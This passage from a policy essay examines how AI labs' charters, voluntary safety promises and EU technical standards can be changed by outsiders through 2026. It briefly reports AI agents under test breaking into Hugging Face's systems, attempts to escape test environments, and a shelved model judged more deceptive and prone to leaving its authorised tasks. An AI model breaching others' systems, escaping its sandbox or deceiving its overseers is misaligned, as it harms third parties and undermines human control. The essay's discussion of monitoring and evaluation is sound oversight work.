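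Delaware set similar conditions. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The company must also notify the state before it makes significant changes to its governance.

These terms are stronger than those OpenAI might otherwise have adopted. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that under earlier proposals the non-profit would mainly have made charitable grants, with little real control of the business. She still doubts how well the new structure will work, because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

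Two Foundation directors are meant to reduce that problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board without a vote. But if most of the other directors serve on both boards, overruling the company would require them to reverse their own decisions.

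Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether to release a model, after an internal group has assessed the risks. That decision stands unless the safety committee intervenes. Outsiders can't easily judge how willing the committee is to do so, and Aprill says companies like OpenAI do not have to make very much public.

A stock market listing could lead OpenAI to ask for changes to its charter. New shareholders might dislike a committee that can stop a product from earning money for reasons not covered by the company's policy. OpenAI's managers might also want special voting shares like those of Anthropic's founders. The bankers selling the shares would have reason to support both requests, since a simpler structure is easier to explain to buyers.

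But Anthropic's listing weakens the argument that OpenAI would need such changes. Investors bought shares that rarely affect a vote, in a company where a trust with no financial interest chooses most of the board. If the Foundation's directors are told that the market won't accept their powers, they can cite that listing. They could also refuse the changes, since they elect OpenAI's whole board.

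The undertakings also give outsiders a way to resist changes. OpenAI would have to tell Delaware before making a significant change, and campaigners could then press the attorney general to object. But this protection depends on the attorneys general, who are elected in both states and can agree to relax the conditions as well as enforce them.

### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind has no comparable charter. Alphabet can reorganise the lab, merge it with another division or replace its leaders. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure and that Google had refused.

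Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control Alphabet itself through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and together give them a majority. Most of those shares lose their extra votes when sold, so the founders' control shrinks as they sell. Anthropic's founders face almost no such trade-off between selling shares and keeping control. Nothing in Alphabet's structure resembles the Trust or the Foundation, so a DeepMind researcher who wants a binding safety rule has to persuade either Alphabet's management or Page and Brin, who have no obligation to listen.

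### What each clause protects

An entrenched clause can protect a founding purpose or a particular group's control. One way to tell which it protects is to ask what would happen if the people the clause favours changed their minds.

Anthropic's Class F share mainly protects the founders' control. If four founders stopped caring about safety, their 50.1% would be just as useful to them, and nobody could stop them through the general vote. For now the share may also protect the company's purpose, because shareholders can't force the founders to release a model early. Founder control of this kind is common. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

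The Trust does better on this test, since it would still choose most of the directors if the founders lost interest in the mission. Its share has no expiry date, so its position should also strengthen if the founders leave and the Class F share lapses. But the Trust could also drift, because the trustees choose their own successors. Class N keeps companies that sell computing power from voting for more of it, which helps both the founders and the mission.

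OpenAI's undertakings protect the mission most directly, because they bind whoever runs the company and an outside official can enforce them. The Foundation's right to appoint directors also protects the mission if the Foundation's board is willing to disagree with the company, but if the same people run both, it mainly keeps them in office.

A dozen people, seven founders and five trustees if every place is filled, have most of the power to change Anthropic's charter. The staff can act as a group on a few matters, but individual employees, public shareholders and suppliers have little say. At OpenAI, the Foundation's directors and two attorneys general have the most control over the charter.

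Anthropic's listing also made it easier for shareholders to sue. Delaware law lets them sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its public purpose against profit. In a private company, the shareholders suing must together own 2% of the shares, which would have been worth about $19 billion at Anthropic's valuation in May, but in a listed company $2 million of shares is enough. A few early employees or a small charity could now sue, although they would probably struggle to win, because judges give well-informed directors without a conflict of interest wide freedom.

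The woman with ten years to give can't plan on becoming a trustee, because the existing trustees choose new ones. Christiano's appointment at OpenAI shows that a safety researcher can reach a similar position, but he was already one of the best-known people in the field. She has a better chance of working for one of the two attorneys general, whose offices have to read OpenAI's notices and decide whether to object.

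## What have the labs changed since 2025, and what made them change?

Most of a lab's safety promises are outside its charter, so executives can rewrite a testing policy or postpone a model without asking shareholders or an attorney general. Reformers therefore have a better chance of influencing these decisions than the ones in the last section. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all made important changes of this kind since February 2025, some of which made the labs more careful and some less. Changes in both directions are evidence that the labs' norms are still easy to change.

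### Promises that Google and Anthropic withdrew

On 4 February 2025 Google published new AI principles that dropped the weapons pledge it had made after the Maven campaign in 2018 and its promise to avoid surveillance that broke international norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles still promise human oversight and respect for international law. Dropping the two promises did Google little visible harm and removed an obstacle to its military contract of 2026.

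In its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more dangerous and to pause training if the safeguards fell behind. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard no longer required defences against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to the systems that handle a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic applied the rest of the standard to Opus 4, but the timing suggests it would have struggled to meet the old wording.

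A larger revision in February 2026 dropped the promise to pause alone, which Anthropic could have lost revenue by keeping. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while its competitors raced ahead. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added promises that mostly require staff time, such as regular public reports on the risks of its models.

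Google's pledge lasted about 80 months and Anthropic's about 29. This comparison leaves out pledges still in force, so the typical pledge probably lasts longer. Still, someone who won either promise early in a ten-year career would have seen it disappear before that career ended.

### How the summer incidents changed the labs' plans

In the summer of 2026, several OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported two incidents of its own in late July. Both companies then paused some of their training, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

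The labs also changed their controls. OpenAI added monitoring meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes, and to pause the activity automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. These controls may last longer than a written promise to pause, because they stay on until someone decides to switch them off, while a promise needs managers to keep it under pressure.

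A pseudonymous commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, suggested that the pauses were a success for *Pacing the Frontier*, the staff letter of July. That seems to give the letter too much credit, because it asked the US government for tools, and a company whose agents have just attacked another business has good reason to stop and investigate anyway. But executives did learn from the letter how many of their staff were worried. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, counted 533 signers from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI on 28 July. That is about a tenth of Anthropic's workforce in September, and perhaps one in twenty at OpenAI, a much larger share than had signed February's letter about the Pentagon.

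The labs were already discussing a slowdown before the incidents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in early June that Anthropic thought the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. Anthropic had also been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 in all. So the incidents probably did more to change when and how firmly the labs acted than to give them the idea.

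Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down. A lab that pauses after an incident hasn't committed to pausing before the next one.

### Amodei's September essay and the embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI development, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what more capable misaligned agents might do. He urged every frontier lab to act as if the incident had happened to it.

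Dario Amodei's plan had three steps: embedded evaluators at every lab, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reported that they would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Within a day, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile.

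#### What Anthropic allowed

Anthropic took 33 days to start. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access, and that it was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the METR team had six people and that Anthropic could not veto their findings.

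That is true of METR's conclusions but not of its evidence. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. As a result, readers often can't check METR's reasons for its conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that could speed up other developers. METR could still give its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

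Even so, these are better terms than METR had at OpenAI in June. METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

#### What OpenAI allowed

On 16 November, OpenAI announced a programme narrower than the one Altman had promised 65 days earlier. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, with "scoped rules of access", looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo may tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work.

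OpenAI's protocols also cover assessors' discussions with employees. Clear rules on this are worth having after the dispute over Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that OpenAI's pilot gave assessors much more restricted access than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he praises the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI was not forced to admit them. He also notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

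If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI made a strong promise because of a rival's example, and an agreement with the government then let it substitute a weaker one. The pilot could still grow into what Altman described, and four months is long enough for the assessors to find out which restrictions hinder their work.

### OpenAI's shelved model, monitoring and Model Spec

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September Reuters reported that the company had dropped the release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

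Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so OpenAI went without a new flagship for roughly two to six weeks longer than planned. It also lost some of the work on the abandoned model, though much of that probably went into the next one. By the test given at the start, the decision is evidence that OpenAI's strategy is still open to change, since the company held back a profitable product because of signs of danger. OpenAI based the decision on its own tests, and no outsider is known to have asked for it. But the decision came sixteen days after Altman publicly agreed to pace development, when releasing a deceptive model would have been especially embarrassing.

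OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents improved with outside help. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several new weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI wrote that month in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Wider monitoring takes computing power and staff time but doesn't require the company to give up sales. OpenAI would probably have extended its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in even without the reviewers, but they could tell it where the gaps were.

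On 29 October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI argued in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

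This change is hard to call a tightening or a loosening. General values can guide a model through situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but they are harder to check, because outsiders can more easily show that a model broke a specific rule than that it showed too little care. The rewrite shows that OpenAI can still reorganise one of its basic documents in a single revision, but not that anyone outside the company had much say in it.

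### What Anthropic had done by its November essay

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, and this time he had more to report than an intention. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that the embedded evaluators had begun work, and describes other steps that Anthropic hoped to formalise over time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments and not permanent commitments. They were at different stages:

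- Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that build its models, to safety and security work. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.
- It had held back the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. It had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it tested the controls. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei calling such delays costly.
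- It had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. The new date was January instead of November, and Amodei said he would postpone it again if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety and security.
- It had promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety and security work could use the model straight away.

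Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay to pretraining. He said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He argued that a six-week delay is substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

He may well have acted before any new incident forced him to, but he was under a lot of pressure. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters stood outside its headquarters and called for a ban on AI that improves itself.

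A six-week delay would cost Anthropic about $8 billion in sales over the first year, by the same rough calculation used earlier for a three-month delay. This assumes that starting six weeks late makes the finished model six weeks late, and that growth stops during the delay. Anthropic might make up some of the time later.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. The shares rose 15.9% that day, adding about $260 billion to the company's value, assuming the share count implied by its first-day valuation. One day's trading is poor evidence of how investors value a delay, and some buyers may have been reacting to weekend rumours, which Nolan also mentions, that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption. But the rise gives no support to the idea that shareholders will punish every delay, which was one of the main reasons to expect a listed lab to become rigid.

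### What the changes have in common

| Change | How fast | Cost to the lab | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google drops its weapons pledge (February 2025) | One announcement, after almost seven years | None visible | Rivals and military demand |
| Anthropic narrows its security standard, then drops its promise to pause alone (May 2025, February 2026) | Security change made about a week before the standard applied | None; it avoided possible delays | Rivals and a deadline |
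| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training (summer 2026) | Within weeks of the incidents | Two weeks of some training at OpenAI, several at Anthropic | Their own incidents |
| Anthropic and OpenAI let in embedded evaluators (October and November 2026) | 33 days and 65 days after promising | Little money, some secrecy | Incidents at Anthropic; a rival's example at OpenAI |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Shortly before the planned release | About two to six weeks without a new flagship | Its own tests, after the incidents |
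| OpenAI widens its internal monitoring (by October 2026) | By the month the outside review appeared | Computing power and staff time | Incidents and outside evaluators |
| OpenAI rewrites its Model Spec (October 2026) | One revision | Little | Its own view of what capable models need |
| Anthropic delays its next model (November 2026) | 11 weeks after the September essay | Six weeks or more, perhaps $8 billion in sales | Incidents, staff and public critics |

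In both cases from before the summer of 2026, a lab loosened a promise, and all the stricter commitments that required labs to give something up came afterwards. These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so the real pattern may be less clear. For example, Anthropic's transfer of engineers to security in April doesn't fit. Still, the contrast suggests that incidents reopened a formative window that competition had been closing.

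Three Mile Island also prompted the nuclear industry to change, but the Hugging Face incident was far milder. By Amodei's account, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, yet two labs stopped some of their training and one let in outsiders. So reformers may not have to wait for a disaster. They may also have less time than the nuclear reformers had, because people forget a near miss sooner than an accident.

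None of the costly changes clearly came without outside pressure, though shelving GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest. But by autumn 2026 the labs were facing incidents, staff letters and protests all at once, so any decision would have followed some form of pressure. A quieter year would be a better test of what their executives do unprompted.

Executives made all of these decisions, and other people influenced them by changing what the executives knew or feared. The outside reviewers, for example, found weaknesses that OpenAI's staff had missed. Governments had less to do with the tightening than one might expect, although they can act quickly. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

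Google and Anthropic both cited competition when they loosened their promises, but competition for staff can spread good practices. Amodei says he tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care. Even so, if the woman with ten years to offer turns down a job at a lab, she has a small way to influence it by saying exactly which policy put her off.

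The standard set at the beginning also requires a change to last, and it is too early to say whether the tightening will, because the oldest of these measures is only a few months old. The labs have had more time to restore the promises they loosened, and Google has not restored its pledge. Anthropic's record is more mixed, because nine months after giving up its promise to pause alone, it chose on its own to delay a model. Its written policy had become weaker while its behaviour became more cautious, so readers cannot reliably infer one from the other.

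### Are voluntary changes worth winning?

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, gives the main objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei's worries did not stop him from taking Anthropic public. Karpf thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. The history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy supports his point about revision.

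Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and can fine them. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the lab's staff earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. If the lab's own funders pay them well, they lose their independence. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

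Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, which could delay evaluators who want to go and work for the company. Joe Benton moved from Anthropic to METR, so people don't always choose the higher salary. But none of this gives evaluators any power over a lab that wants to end the arrangement, and METR's heavily redacted report shows how much already depends on Anthropic's consent.

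Each commitment also binds only one company. In his November essay, Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors, but Anthropic is trying only 14 days on its own. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) calculates that if the point of no return is six model generations away, waiting 14 days for each would gain less than three months. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop even if its rivals don't.

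Amodei thinks halting development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Johnson reads him as saying that Anthropic won't hold back alone while competitors pass it. So far, the company seems willing to slow down alone for weeks but not for many months. Slowing down together faces legal obstacles. Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow waiver of competition law so that labs can discuss safety, but Constantin reports that the European Union abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.

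The best reply to Karpf is that voluntary measures can prepare the way for law. A company that already follows a rule can't easily tell legislators that the rule is impractical, and Amodei's November essay bases its principles for legislation partly on what Anthropic is trying. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, said on 9 September that OpenAI was also pushing for mandatory national safety requirements and would support state laws until Congress acts.

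Voluntary trials also show legislators what a law would need to contain. METR has published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions. Anyone drafting powers for an official evaluator could use it to decide which kinds of evidence labs should have to release.

The danger is that legislators will copy the weaker version. If they made 14 days the normal waiting period because one company had managed it, the law would end up worse than Amodei's own proposal. They could also model embedded evaluators' access on OpenAI's limited pilot rather than Anthropic's broader access. People inside a lab who want their work to influence the law therefore have good reason to push for strong terms in the trial and to help the evaluators explain publicly where those terms fell short.

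## When can outsiders still change a technical standard for AI?

If legislators turned a lab's voluntary practice into law, someone would still have to define what counts as an adequate test or a complete record. For high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, the EU's AI Act leaves most of these definitions to standards committees. Following the resulting harmonised standards is the easiest way for a company to show that it complies, though not the only one.

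Two committees develop most technical standards for AI. ISO and IEC set up their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, in 2017, according to *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (2025). CEN and CENELEC set up their own joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. JTC 21 writes the harmonised standards for the AI Act.

### The stages of a standard

Only national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, vote on a finished text. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that each country has one member at ISO. An individual joins her national body's AI committee, often through an employer that pays the fee, and the body can then nominate her to the working group that drafts the text. She can write a clause there, but she can affect the vote only by persuading her national committee.

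| Stage | ISO/IEC (SC 42) | CEN and CENELEC (JTC 21) | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start, and at least four or five must promise experts | National bodies decide, often after a request from the Commission | Everything, including the scope |
| Working draft | Nominated experts and partner organisations write by consensus | The same, with Commission officials observing and advising | Nearly all of the text |
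| Committee draft | National bodies send comments | No separate stage, but the Commission reviews drafts meant to support the Act | Whole clauses |
| Public enquiry | National bodies vote and comment for 12 weeks | The same, and they pass on comments from the public | Technical details, and more if the vote fails |
| Final vote | National bodies vote yes or no | The same, unless a successful enquiry lets them skip it | Little beyond wording errors |
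| Review | National bodies keep, revise or withdraw the standard, normally within five years | The same | Everything, if they choose to revise |

An international draft standard passes its enquiry if two thirds of the committee's active members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A European draft needs the support of 55% of the national bodies that vote, and the countries in favour must have 65% of the combined population of all the countries voting.

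The public enquiry is the easiest stage for an outsider to join. Any interested party in a member country can comment without belonging to the national body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). But the project's editor proposes an answer to each comment, and the working group then discusses any answer that someone asks it to reconsider. An outsider whose comment the editor rejects will probably need an ally in the group to get it reconsidered.

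People who can take part in drafting a standard have more influence while it is still a working draft. Kris Shrishak, who took part in European standard-setting for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, says drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for text. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and set the terms of the discussion. A small charity could do the same if it had a good draft ready, but few do.

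SC 42 had projects at every stage in February 2026, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Its members had just approved a project on how to evaluate large language models, so that work was only beginning. Guidance on human oversight was already in its final ballot, too late for anyone to rewrite it.

### How EN 18286 became a harmonised standard

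On 22 May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI. One was the quality management system, meaning the procedures a company uses to design, test, document and monitor its products.

The committee first had to decide whether it needed a new text. SC 42 was producing a management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, under an editor from Microsoft, and large American companies wanted Europe to use it. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that this dispute delayed the work by more than a year. The European Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable, partly because it deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights.

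JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard, EN 18286. By the test used for the labs, this window was open. People objected to the international text and got a different one. Without their objections, this probably would not have happened, since 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's are direct copies of international ones. But the objectors included experts already on the committee, the Commission agreed with them, and they won before drafting had properly begun.

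In October 2025, with work on AI standards far behind schedule, CEN and CENELEC adopted measures that their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called exceptional. Small groups would finish the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its enquiry could skip the final vote. ETUC reported that they also put new proposals on hold that autumn. Several committee members warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

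According to adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, EN 18286 was out for enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. It failed both approval criteria, with too few national bodies in favour and those bodies representing too small a share of the population. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in early March to settle the disputed ones.

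The final vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June, according to iTeh's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. It took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. That was almost 41 months after the Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard published to support the Act.

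Because the draft failed its enquiry vote, its critics had another 20 weeks before the final vote closed. If it had passed, CEN and CENELEC could have published it without another vote. Outsiders should therefore treat the enquiry as their last chance to change any other fast-track draft, and start recruiting allies before it opens.

### How late standards delayed the law

Companies were due to meet the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026, but no harmonised standard was in force by then. In 2024, the Commission's Joint Research Centre had reported that committee members were struggling to agree on which standards to write and what each should cover.

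In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under it, the high-risk rules would have applied once standards and other support were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and law enforcement, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as machinery, apply from August 2028. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI still took effect on 2 August 2026.

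The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before the old deadline. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), legislators gave "the delayed preparation of standards" as one reason for the change.

A committee of mostly private experts helped to delay a law by 16 months, though nobody on the committee voted for a delay. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of stalling on purpose. They offered no proof, and the committee had an unusually hard job, because nobody had used harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights before. But a company that wanted more time had little reason to hurry. The fixed dates weaken the incentive to stall, unless companies expect legislators to postpone the rules again.

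The Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the committees fail. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans to do so at that stage. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw want the Commission to use this power for politically contested standards, because they think well-resourced companies can influence the current process to serve their interests. Outsiders would then direct much of their lobbying at Commission officials instead of the committees.

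### Who takes part, and what it costs

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who appeared to belong to JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 16% came from universities and think tanks, and 9% from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each.

The Commission gave the Ombudsman a very different account, citing a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Of the 195 people eligible for the survey, 146 replied.

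These figures may conflict less than they seem to. Excluding consultants lowers Corporate Europe Observatory's figure for industry's share to 38%, and some consultants may well have described themselves as independent in the survey. It matters who pays them, but the committee's rules make that hard to find out. Participants promise not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation, and even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert.

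Headcounts also miss the influence a multinational can gain by joining the national body in every country where it has an office. One expert described hearing people from seven countries make very similar points in a meeting, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations.

The national committees, whose positions decide the votes, look even less balanced. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society made up two of the 89 members of the British committee and 4% of the French one. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) attributes the low participation of academics and civil society partly to limited resources and partly to not knowing that they can take part.

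Taking part mostly requires time and travel. Experts usually cover their own expenses, and one non-profit waited nine months to get access to documents. DIN's edition of the draft quality standard started at €149.80 (DIN, 2026), although the Greek standards body put the draft text, *prEN 18286* (2025), on its website. Standards bodies fund themselves partly by charging for access (*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, 2025), which gives them a commercial reason to keep drafts private.

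The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standard-setting. ETUC, which represents workers, gets about €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, roughly a seventh of what OpenAI's UK subsidiary spent on its average employee in 2025. The four organisations have no vote, but the funding has given them some influence. Small Business Standards, for example, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286.

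In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission's president about the lack of public access to JTC 21's agendas, minutes and membership. On 27 November her office published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). If the Commission acts on the request, outsiders will be able to see whom they need to persuade. The Commission has so far argued that it must protect the standards bodies' commercial interests and that drafts are not yet law.

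### Private standard-setters and auditors

Private organisations can move faster because they don't need dozens of countries to agree. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members fund it, and it publishes reports on how to assess and manage the risks of the most capable models. These reports are much closer to the labs' work than anything in EN 18286. But members can ignore them, and the forum holds no enquiry where outsiders can comment.

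Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 with about $7.5 million from donors. AVERI works out what a credible outside audit would involve and tries to get companies, insurers and governments to demand one, rather than auditing labs itself. It is small enough for a new researcher to have a real say in its proposals, but no lab has to accept them.

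These groups will matter most if someone with more power adopts their work. An insurer could make an audit a condition of cover, or a legislator could copy a definition into a bill. A private body that depends on the labs for money or access may soften its proposals to keep them involved, so anyone adopting its work should check its funding.

### Are standards now the cheaper place to act?

A newcomer can become influential on a standards committee quite quickly. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. Becoming one of the five most influential people at Anthropic would be much harder. Some committees are also short of help. James Davenport, who leads the JTC 21 group on data and bias, asked listeners in his slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, to seek nomination by their national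 bodies or email him suggestions.

JTC 21 also still had 35 standards in development in July 2026, and had published 18, according to ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. EN 18286 is fixed until its review, but drafts on bias and on the quality of training data were not due to reach the Commission until June, with their enquiries to follow.

But these standards have little to do with the most dangerous things a frontier lab might do, because they apply to companies that provide systems the Act classifies as high-risk. A lab would have to meet them if it sold a hiring tool, but not merely because it trained a model that could break into other companies' computers. The Act covers the most capable general-purpose models through a separate Code of Practice.

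Many of the standards also regulate how a company manages its work rather than how safe the result is. Shrishak points out that a company can meet every requirement and still cause harm. Rules about management can still help, as they did in the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island. But the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sent inspectors into the plants, whereas most providers of high-risk AI will assess themselves.

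The standard that would matter most to the labs, one for general-purpose models, may not exist yet. The Act allows for harmonised standards on these models, which companies could use in place of the Code of Practice, but the Commission's 2025 request covered only high-risk systems. Anyone who persuades the Commission to request such a standard, and helps decide its scope, could have more influence than someone who sends many comments on a finished draft. The four organisations with EU funding have an advantage because the Commission consults them before it makes a request.

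The strongest argument against this plan is how long it would take. If a standard on general-purpose models took as long as EN 18286, a request in January 2027 would produce something usable in about June 2030. That would probably be too late if AI progresses as fast as Joe Benton expects, but if progress is slower, the request looks worth making.

The woman with ten years to give may not have to choose between standards work and another job, since many experts do both. A safety researcher at a lab could ask her national standards body to nominate her, and she would know much more about frontier models than most of the committee. But she would also be one more industry representative, so she should agree with her employer beforehand on whether she may argue for rules it opposes.

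## Are AI regulators and government safety institutes still open to shaping?

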